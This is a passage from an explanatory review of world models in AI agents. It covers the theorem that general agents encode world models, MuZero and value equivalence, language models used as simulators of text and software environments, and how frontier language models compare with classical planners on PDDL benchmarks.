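Suppose an investigator wants to know how often "right" takes the agent from position 3 to position 4. The true figure is 0.9, but the investigator can't test the floor or look inside the agent, and can only give it goals and watch what it does. The investigator asks it to try going right from position 3, return to position 3 and try again, until it has made 50 attempts. The agent can achieve the overall goal in either of two ways:

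- Open with a step left, then succeed in at most k of the 50 attempts.
- Open by staying put, then succeed in more than k of them.

The opening action shows which option the agent has chosen. The investigator repeats the question for every k from 0 to 50. Around the point where the better option changes, the chances of success are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
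| 43 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 44 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 45 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 46 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The best possible agent stays put for every k up to 44 and steps left from 45 onwards. The investigator divides 45 by 50 and gets 0.9, the right answer.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the less likely option only if that option's chance of success is at least 90% of the other's. At k = 44, the less likely option would need a chance of at least 0.55 but has only 0.38. At k = 45, it would need at least 0.51 but has only 0.43. The imperfect agent therefore has to switch at the same point as the perfect one in this case.

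In general, an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Let k* be the switching point. The rule about failure rates implies that "at most k* successes" and "at least k* successes" both have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 0.47 when δ is 0.1. So k* can't be very far from the average number of successes. A standard result called Chebyshev's inequality puts it within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average. For N attempts, the standard deviation is √(N × P(1 − P)). Dividing by N to turn numbers of successes into probabilities gives

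|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for trying to go right from position 3 and one for the result. The opening action uses one more, so N attempts give a depth of n = 2N + 1. Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's formula.

### How accurate must the model be?

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.9, the error is at most

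√( 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (100 × 0.9) ) = √0.002 ≈ 0.045.

The same formula gives these limits for other cases:

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 0.9 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.014 |

The agent in the last row may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. If it meets even that standard on goals with 1,001 sub-goals, its choices must reflect the transition probabilities about as accurately as the choices of a much more reliable agent do on goals with 101 sub-goals.

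In the right-hand column, the possible error at a depth of 101 for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. If an action has a 1% chance of some result, the chance that the result never occurs in 50 attempts is 0.99^50, or about 61%. "At most k" is therefore the best option even at k = 0, and for every higher k. The agent would make the same choices if the result had any probability from zero to about 1.4%. An agent can therefore be very competent at goals of this depth without knowing about rare transitions, which might include a fall down a staircase.

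Richens and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions, with longer records for some agents, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the estimates fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula suggests.

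This happened even though none of the agents met the theorem's conditions. At every depth, every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes its failure rate 1 and the formula's limit infinite. In practice, doing well on average was enough. But the experiment used a tiny world with 20 states, and it doesn't show that the method would work on a robot in a kitchen.

### Agents that the theorem doesn't cover

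An agent that seeks only immediate results doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. To be in position 4 at the next step, an agent at position 3 should go right, whether the move works 90% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove in general that the choices of an agent that is perfect at achieving one-step goals place no limit on the value of any single transition probability.

The theorem doesn't apply to narrow agents either. If the charger is always at position 5, "always go right" is the best policy however slippery the floor is. Even the longer list, which covers every pair of position and goal, would be the same for any chance of slipping. We can infer that chance from an agent's choices only if its goals require it to weigh one risk against another, and few tasks do this as directly as a choice between at most 45 successes and more than 45.

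Brooks's robots are in the same position, since they didn't have to carry out long sequences of arbitrary goals. When Richens and colleagues claim that there is no model-free path to a general agent, they mean that such an agent must end up with a world model. A model-free training method could still produce one, provided that the agent acquires the information in that model along the way. Bush and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that this can happen. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied an agent that had learned to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without a built-in model. They could read the agent's plans from its activations, and altering those plans changed what it did.

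The theorem can't establish anything of this kind, because it concerns the agent's choices and not what produces them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an agent could consist of an enormous list of the right action for every history and goal. An investigator could calculate the transition probabilities from the list, although the agent never would. This agent would satisfy the theorem but fail Thobani's test, because it makes no predictions.

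No real agent could store such a list, because the number of possible goals grows too quickly with depth. The corridor's transition table is much smaller and works for every goal. A compact and very general agent would therefore plausibly use something like the table, but this argument relies on the table's smaller size and is not part of the proof.

The method can also miss what an agent knows. Someone who knows exactly how slippery a floor is but can't do the arithmetic for 50 attempts will give the investigator poor answers. A probe might find this knowledge even when the agent's choices don't reveal it.

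### Randomness, simpler goals and hidden states

The proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can always see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options in the investigator's question succeeds half the time on average, whatever k is, because the chances of the two options add up to 1. The best possible agent can do at most twice as well, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is at most 0.5, even though its choices reveal nothing. An agent with a failure rate below 0.5 has to favour the better option whenever the difference between the two is large enough. The guarantee is still weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise.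 For 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.9, the error could be as large as 0.085, compared with 0.045.

Cifuentes also shows that the goals can be much simpler. "At most 45 successes in 50 attempts" combines every order in which the successes and failures could occur, and the investigator's two options together include 2^50 sequences, or about a quadrillion. The agent only needs to choose between two sequences, such as succeeding 21 times in a row or failing on the first attempt. In the corridor, the probability of 21 successes in a row is 0.9^21, or 0.109, slightly more than the 0.1 chance of failing on the first attempt. The probability of 22 in a row is 0.098, slightly less. If a perfect agent changes its choice between 21 and 22, the investigator can conclude that the probability of success is between about 0.897 and 0.901. With such goals, the error shrinks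 roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. The proof works because the goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach position 3 and try going right as many times as necessary, without knowing it has done so. The only decision it has to make is the first one, and for that it has to know which option is more likely.

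Cifuentes points out that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If we stated them in terms of what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be perfect without knowing anything about its environment. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long. People usually judge a robot by whether it finishes in a reasonable time, so the theorem shows less about robots with poor sensors than its title suggests.

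### New goals and new environments

Achieving new goals in a familiar environment is different from adapting when the environment changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related theorem, that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables affect which others.

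A transition table doesn't always contain that information. Suppose the state of a street is whether it is raining and whether the pavement is wet. The table gives the probability of each combination an hour from now, and an agent can use it to plan for any goal. But the combination "raining and wet" has the same probability whether rain wets the pavement or a wet pavement brings rain. If a cleaner starts hosing the pavement every morning, an agent that believes wet pavement brings rain will expect more rain. This is again the difference between observing and intervening, but here someone other than the agent intervenes.

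Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. An agent with a perfect transition function could therefore plan perfectly in its current environment but make mistakes if the environment's dynamics change.

### MuZero: planning without predicting the world

The theorems allow for agents that plan very well in one domain using a model that is wrong about much of the world. The best-known candidate is DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020). One part of MuZero turns what it observes, such as the position on a chessboard, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state and the reward. A third part estimates a hidden state's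 value and suggests which actions to take. To choose a move, MuZero searches through many possible sequences of actions, computing the hidden state that follows each action.

Training adjusts all three parts of MuZero's model so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match those from actual games and searches. Nothing in training compares an imagined hidden state with the position that would really follow, so the model can leave out or distort anything that doesn't affect those three predictions. Even so, MuZero equalled its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, where AlphaZero was given the rules to plan with.

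Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined what a model of this kind has to get right. Take a set of policies π and a set of functions v, each of which assigns a value to every state. A model with rewards r̂ and transition probabilities P̂ is value-equivalent to the true environment if, for every state s and every π and v in those sets,

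Σ π(a | s) × [ r̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s' | s, a) × v(s') ] = Σ π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s' | s, a) × v(s') ].

The outer sums run over actions and the inner ones over next states. (The original definition also discounts later rewards, which makes no difference to the idea.) Each side is the reward that the policy can expect from one step, plus the value of where it ends up. The two sides can be equal even if P̂ and P are very different:

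- World: pressing a button opens the left room, worth 10, half the time, and the right room, worth 0, otherwise.
- Model: pressing the button always opens the middle room, worth 5.

The button never opens the middle room, so the model is wrong every time. But it gives the correct value for pressing the button, 5, so an agent that uses it will rightly press the button rather than accept a sure 4. The mistake matters only if the values change, for example if the agent's goal becomes entering the left room. The button then gives the agent an even chance of success, but the model puts that chance at zero.

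Grimm and colleagues show that the more policies and functions we include, the fewer models qualify. If we include all of them, only the true environment qualifies. This fits with the theorem about general agents. Many wrong models can serve an agent with one goal, and each further goal rules some of them out. MuZero trains separately for each game and has a single aim in each, so its success at chess doesn't conflict with the theorem.

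MuZero's training encourages value equivalence for the policies MuZero follows while learning, but doesn't guarantee it for others. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) tested how well trained models estimated the value of policies that had not produced their training data. The estimates were less accurate for less familiar policies. This limited how much MuZero could improve its play by planning, because finding a better policy means evaluating policies it hasn't tried. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found that the hidden states MuZero predicted for a series of actions could drift away from the ones it computed after observing the results.

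He and colleagues also found why the search still works. MuZero's policy guides the search towards actions to which it already gives a high probability, and the model is more accurate for these actions because they are common in the training data. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no such guidance and learned to exploit the model error that made fireballs vanish. MuZero mostly avoids the parts of its model that are wrong, which helps it play but makes the model less useful for other purposes. If the same is true of its chess model, a coach could not rely on the model to show a beginner why a bad plan fails, because MuZero would rarely have played such a plan in training.

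## Can language models predict what an action will do?

A language model can make its predictions in words, whereas MuZero predicts the future as lists of numbers that no person can read. Researchers give the language model a description of the present state and an action, and it writes a description of the next state. For example, if the description mentions an empty cup in a sink and the action is to turn on the tap, the model should write that the tap is on and the cup is full of water. To simulate a longer plan, a program gives each new description back to the model with the next action.

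The language model here predicts the result of an action, as the corridor's transition table did. Training on ordinary text may be enough for it to make these predictions about taps and cups, although Zhu notes that further training on records of actions and their results can improve them.

### Reasoning via Planning

The approach goes back to Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. At the time, people usually got plans from language models through chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps one after another. For a plan, the model lists only the actions, not the states they lead to, and it can't go back if an action turns out badly.

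RAP uses one language model, with different prompts, to suggest actions and to predict their results. Hao and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which an agent rearranges up to five blocks into given stacks and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose the goal is to have red on yellow and orange on red. Putting orange on red first achieves half of the goal, but red then can't be moved onto yellow until orange is taken off. A planner that looks a few moves ahead can discover this and try another order.

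To look ahead, RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures over many rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Starting from the present state, the search follows promising actions down the tree until it reaches a state it hasn't yet explored.
2. It considers several actions from there, and the language model predicts the state that each would produce.
3. It simulates further steps from one of these states, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, until it reaches the goal or a limit on depth.
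4. It uses the rewards along the path to update its estimate of every action on it.

In Blocksworld, the reward for an action depends on how probable the language model considers the action and how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets. To choose which branch to follow, the search gives each action a in state s the score

Q(s, a) + w × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the current estimate of future reward, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and w is a fixed weight. Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. It has tried one action eight times, with an estimate of 0.6, and another twice, with an estimate of 0.4. Their scores are 1.14 and 1.47, so it tries the neglected action next, in case the low estimate was bad luck.

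After 10 or 20 rounds, RAP outputs the best path it has found. These were the shares of puzzles solved, by the number of moves needed:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP let a small model do better than GPT-4 overall, though only narrowly on the longest puzzles. But unlike the other methods, RAP used an ordinary program to list the legal moves in Blocksworld, so the language model only had to rate them and predict their effects. The result shows that searching through a language model's predictions is useful, but not that the model could identify legal moves itself.

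For school maths problems, the language model did propose the actions itself. An action was a smaller question, such as how many apples Ann has left, and the state was the list of values worked out so far. A single chain of thought solved 29.4% of the problems, and RAP solved 48.6% with ten rounds. Taking the most common answer from ten chains of thought solved 46.8%, so most of the improvement came from trying more than once.

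Later work changed how the model makes its predictions. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned one model to judge whether an action is possible in a given state and another to predict the action's effects. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) predicts the next state and reward from its current understanding of a game's rules.

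### GPT-4 and the cup in the sink

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic measurement of how well a language model simulates text games. It used 31 games about everyday science and described each state as a list of objects and their properties. It tested GPT-4 separately on predicting the direct effect of an action, such as the tap turning on, and on predicting what happens next without further action, such as the cup filling.

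When prompts included the game's rules and something changed, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct results of actions and 49.7% of the changes that then happened on their own. When it had to predict both at once, its best score was 59.9%. Most of its mistakes involved arithmetic, common sense or science, such as working out a new temperature. Without the rules, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 24.4% of the changes that happened on their own.

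Wang and colleagues also report that four of their own researchers were right 80% of the time and GPT-4 only 49%. That comparison exaggerates the difference. The team chose the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst at predicting direct results, then picked examples so that it would get about half of them right.

### Training a model to simulate

GPT-4 had no special training for this task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained much smaller models on records of GPT-4o acting in text environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, SciWorld simulates science experiments, TextWorld is an adventure game and WebShop is an online shop. For StableToolBench, a collection of calls to software tools, they used existing public data. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly:

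| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Part of the gain from fine-tuning must come from learning each environment's phrasing. A model that correctly predicts an open door still fails if it words the sentence differently from the environment, which may be why GPT-5 without examples did worse in ALFWorld than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, so it didn't have to infer what was in a closed drawer.

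The fine-tuned simulators had still learned more than phrasing. In ALFWorld, agents succeeded about as often in the simulator as in the real environment, even with new layouts and new types of room. The simulators' accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 training records in the three rule-governed worlds, but it was still improving at 160,000 in StableToolBench.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends this method to software that agents now use at work. Alibaba's Qwen team trained models on more than 10 million records from seven domains: outside tools, search engines, command-line terminals, programming projects, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The models write out their reasoning before each prediction. In one example, a terminal command requests a page from a local server. The model infers that the server never started because a program it needs is missing, and predicts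 that the request will return nothing and the next program will report an error.

The team tested the models on 2,170 real responses. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the true response and marked it for format, facts, consistency, realism and quality. The contents of a file had to match exactly, but a timestamp only had to be plausible, which avoids much of the problem with phrasing. These are some of the scores out of 100:

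| Model | All seven domains | Terminal | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version | 58.71 | 57.73 | 37.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 53.69 | 37.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 57.51 | 29.30 |
| Qwen3.5 of the same size, without the training | 54.74 | 55.30 | 30.81 |

The lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point on a test that the developers designed and ran. The four-point gain over the untrained version is better evidence that the training worked. Every model did badly on search, where a correct prediction requires knowing what is on the web. The models also received the true history before each prediction, so the test doesn't measure what happens when a simulator continues from its own mistakes.

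### How errors compound

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent and never corrected. The probability that a 50-step simulation is right throughout is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over long simulations:

| Accuracy per step | Right for 10 steps | Right for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
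| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for GPT-4. At 59.9% accuracy per step, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps right.

Errors aren't independent, because a mistaken description becomes the starting point for the next prediction. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested this by planting a false fact in a simulated state. The false fact continued to affect the results when the model predicted each state from its previous prediction. Its effect faded when the model instead reasoned about the whole series of actions without taking its predicted states as new inputs.

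The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because many errors do no harm. To test long simulations, Li, Wang and colleagues had agents carry out tasks inside the simulator and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' normal success rate. The table compares their results for the Qwen simulator with what its accuracy per step would lead us to expect over ten steps:

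| Environment | Exact match per step | Expected chance of ten exact steps | Replay success ÷ normal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 99% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 87% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 3% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 10% | 0.67 |

In TextWorld, nearly a third of the simulator's predictions differed from the real text, yet plans made in the simulator usually worked. The WebShop simulator's predictions matched exactly more often, but it was much less reliable for planning. Searching the real shop can bring up products that the simulator could not predict.

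Real observations can correct this kind of error. When Li, Wang and colleagues began WebShop simulations with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to almost 1. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists regularly returning to observed evidence as one of several partial remedies. An agent can also replan after every step, so that it needs only short simulations.

The simulators were less reliable for weak agents, whose actions differed from those in the training records. In WebShop, GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 6% normally and 1% in the replays. Training on records from a mixture of agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised its ratio in SciWorld from 0.49 to 0.81. The Manhattan models trained only on shortest paths had a similar weakness.

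### The detail that decides the plan

The replay ratio compares totals, so it can hide large differences in which tasks were solved. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Qwen3-8B attempt 200 WebShop tasks. It solved 29 in the real shop, and replaying the plans it made in the simulator solved 24, a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks were solved both ways. The simulator had led the agent to different decisions, some of which worked on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

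One explanation is that a simulator can get most details right but miss the one the plan depends on. Suppose a shopper wants a blue shirt, and the real results page shows it among ten products. If the simulator predicts the other nine but leaves out the shirt, its prediction is 90% right, but the shopper will leave without buying the shirt. The shopper would make the right purchase if the simulator predicted only the shirt and two other products, even though seven would be missing.

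Huang and colleagues tested whether common measures of accuracy can tell these cases apart. They altered correct pages by removing either irrelevant content or the product the agent needed, then scored the results, with higher scores meaning better predictions:

| Measure | Irrelevant content missing | Needed product missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
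| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Huang and colleagues' measure | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The first three measures prefer the page that ruins the plan, because it has lost less text. Huang and colleagues' own measure compares how the predicted state and the real one affect a fixed language model's choice of action:

R = −| ℓ(a | predicted state) − ℓ(a | real state) |

Here a is the next action in a recorded session, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the fixed model gives it. R is zero, its maximum, if the recorded action is equally likely in both states, and it is lower if the prediction makes that action either more or less likely. Like value equivalence, R is based on how a model affects decisions, but it uses only one recorded action and one agent's preferences.

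Training a WebShop simulator on this measure hardly changed its exact-match score, from 79.05% to 79.19%, but the number of Qwen3-8B's 29 tasks that survived replay rose from 10 to 14. The numbers are small and Huang and colleagues trained each simulator only once, but the result again shows that simulators with nearly the same average accuracy can lead to different decisions.

Simulators can also make an agent look more capable than it is, which can mislead developers who use them for testing. In TextWorld, a very small agent, Qwen3-0.6B, solved none of 200 tasks in the real game but appeared to solve 85 in the ordinary simulator. With the new training, that number fell to 19.

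### Does a better simulator make a better agent?

Simulators help agents choose actions. Huang and colleagues let agents simulate five possible actions before each step in WebShop and take the most promising one. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 19% to 26%, and Qwen3-8B's from 14.5% to 24%. A simulator with the new training added only another 0.5 and 1.5 points, respectively, or one and three more tasks out of 200. The improvement in replay consistency therefore made little difference to planning one step ahead.

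Li, Wang and colleagues used a simulator only for an agent's decision to pay for a product, which it can't reverse. The agent went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. More checks didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, but only to 62% with up to 50. The version published in 2026 also reports a 15% gain in SciWorld when an agent learned to predict the results of actions before it learned to choose them.

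We don't have a general rule for how much an agent gains from a given improvement in accuracy. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) measures a simulator's usefulness separately from its accuracy, by comparing an agent's total reward with what it would earn using a perfect simulator. Fine-tuned simulators were the most useful in 15 of 20 settings, which shows that training usually helps but not how closely usefulness follows accuracy. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, warns that the two aren't interchangeable. It cites Task2Quiz, a test in which agents' success fell sharply on harder tasks while their answers to questions about the environment stayed about as good. This suggests that agents may know a good deal about their environment and still fail. It gives less support to the survey's conclusion that agents may complete tasks without understanding the world.

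In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a simulator that made false predictions about the world was still useful for training search agents, because it only had to be right about how searching works. The agents trained in invented worlds, such as one set in 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. None of the facts in the search results were true, but the agents still had to learn to reword their queries and combine sources. On a test using the real web, this training raised the smaller agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6.

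When the team simulated outside tools, accuracy alone wasn't enough to improve the agents. After training in the plain simulator, their score on one test of tool use fell from 32.4 to 31.5. It rose to 36.1 when the team gave the simulator details of the hidden state and told it to introduce particular difficulties.

An agent also has to consult its simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents seldom used an available simulator, and that more capable models were less likely to use one. When agents did use one, they often simulated only one future or rejected the simulator's prediction in favor of their own confident reasoning.

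### Having the model write the rules

Instead of asking a language model to predict every step, we can have it write the rules once and let an ordinary program apply them. The rules may be in a programming language such as Python or in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard way to state a planning problem formally. A PDDL description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions, with the preconditions and effects of each. For picking up a block from the table, the rule would be, in words:

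- **Preconditions:** the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty.
- **Effects:** the hand holds the block, the block is no longer on the table, and the hand is no longer empty.

If the language model omits the last effect, the program will let the hand pick up a second block while still holding the first. A person can find and correct that line, which removes the error from every plan. A neural simulator has no such line to correct, and it may handle the hand properly in one story but not in the next. If the program's rules are correct and cover everything that matters, it will also be as accurate after 5,000 steps as after one.

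*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) is an early example of this approach. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes several that followed in 2025. In Code World Models, a language model turns the rules of a game into a Python program, and a tree search uses the program to plan. Text2World measures how well language models write world models in PDDL, and Agent2World divides the writing among several cooperating agents.

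We can test such a program by running it on recorded actions and comparing its output with what happened. But if nobody in the records tried a locked door, a program that lets people walk through locked doors will pass. A planner that searches for the shortest route would then tend to choose routes through locked doors, so we also have to test its plans in the real environment.

The main limitation is that a person or a model must be able to state the rules. Hao and colleagues object that planning with code works only in narrow domains, and the Qwen team makes a similar point about search engines, whose results no short program could reproduce. The two methods can also be combined. In RAP's Blocksworld experiment, a program determined the legal moves and a language model predicted their effects. Writing rules doesn't solve the problem GPT-4 had with the cup in the sink, because the model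 still has to include the rule that running water fills a cup. If it leaves that rule out, the cup will stay empty every time, which at least makes the mistake easy to reproduce and fix.

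## When a language model produces a valid plan, what does that show?

If somebody has written a world's rules in PDDL, we can also give them to a language model and ask for a plan. Researchers have run such tests since 2022, and for the first two years most models failed. By 2026, the best ones solved about as many problems as the strongest classical planners, which search through the rules systematically. But the model receives the rules along with the problem, so its success is weaker evidence of what it has learned than it may seem.

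### A puzzle in PDDL

The rules in a PDDL problem form its domain. The Blocksworld domain has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block and unstack it again. The rule for unstacking block x from block y is:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
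```

"Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, include this small problem in their prompts as an example:

```
(:objects b1 b2 b3 b4)
(:init (ontable b2) (on b4 b2) (on b1 b4) (clear b1)
       (ontable b3) (clear b3) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on b2 b1) (on b4 b3)))
```

Six actions solve it:

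| Step | Action | Stacks afterwards, from the bottom up | In the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | b2-b4-b1, b3 | nothing |
| 1 | unstack b1 from b4 | b2-b4, b3 | b1 |
| 2 | put down b1 | b2-b4, b3, b1 | nothing |
| 3 | unstack b4 from b2 | b2, b3, b1 | b4 |
| 4 | stack b4 on b3 | b2, b3-b4, b1 | nothing |
| 5 | pick up b2 | b3-b4, b1 | b2 |
| 6 | stack b2 on b1 | b3-b4, b1-b2 | nothing |

At step 2, putting b1 on b3 would also be legal, but it would cover the block on which b4 has to go.

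A plan is only a list of actions. A program called a validator checks it by applying the rules to each action in turn, from the starting state onwards. It rejects the plan if any action's preconditions don't hold or if the goal isn't true at the end, so a plausible plan with one illegal step fails.

### "LLMs can't plan"

*PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, turned puzzles like this into English. A typical prompt, from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), lists the actions and restrictions, such as moving only one block at a time, and then describes the starting state and the goal.

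*PlanBench* also disguises the puzzles. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "is on top of" becomes "craves". The rules don't change, so the two versions are identical for a classical planner. The group took the idea from a domain by Drew McDermott to test whether models were reasoning about the rules or relying on the words' usual meanings. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), none of three early models found the shortest plan for more than 8 of 600 puzzles disguised with misleading words.

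Later models became much better at ordinary Blocksworld but not at the disguised version. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report these results for 600 puzzles of each kind, with three to five blocks:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 63% | 0.8% |
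| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back into the originals, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue from results like those in the first three rows that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They argue that planning requires knowledge of the actions and the ability to combine it into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. Language models have plenty of the knowledge, so their plans look good to a reader who never carries them out. But only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, on average, and changing the names made the results worse. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the models were retrieving something like plans in their training data. They also argue that a model takes the same time to produce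 each token, however hard the problem, so it can't be doing a search that takes longer for harder problems. They recommend having the model suggest plans and a separate program check them.

The last row of the table weakened this case. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before its final answer, so it could spend longer on harder problems. It solved 37% of the puzzles even when random strings replaced all the names. It was still unreliable, solving only 24% of 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 ordinary Blocksworld puzzles with impossible goals. It recognised 27% of them as impossible but produced full plans for 54%. It could have rejected those plans by applying the rules it had been given.

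### The verdict overturned

Later models did far better on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks include running a lift, making sandwiches for children with allergies and coordinating planetary rovers. The largest Blocksworld tasks have 477 blocks.

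Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with random strings in place of every name:

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
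| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 fits the old pattern: it solved some problems with familiar names and none with scrambled ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 6% of its score when the names were scrambled. The models also produced some very long valid plans, including a 1,729-step plan from GPT-5.

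The evidence that a language model now rivals the planners is stronger than the evidence that it surpasses them. A lead of 11 tasks is small when the model has one attempt at each, and the total depends on the choice of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. It solved 45 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 30 in one domain, and 16 to 31 in another. A user who ran all three planners in the study (Scorpion Maidu, LAMA and DecStar) on every task would solve at least 253.

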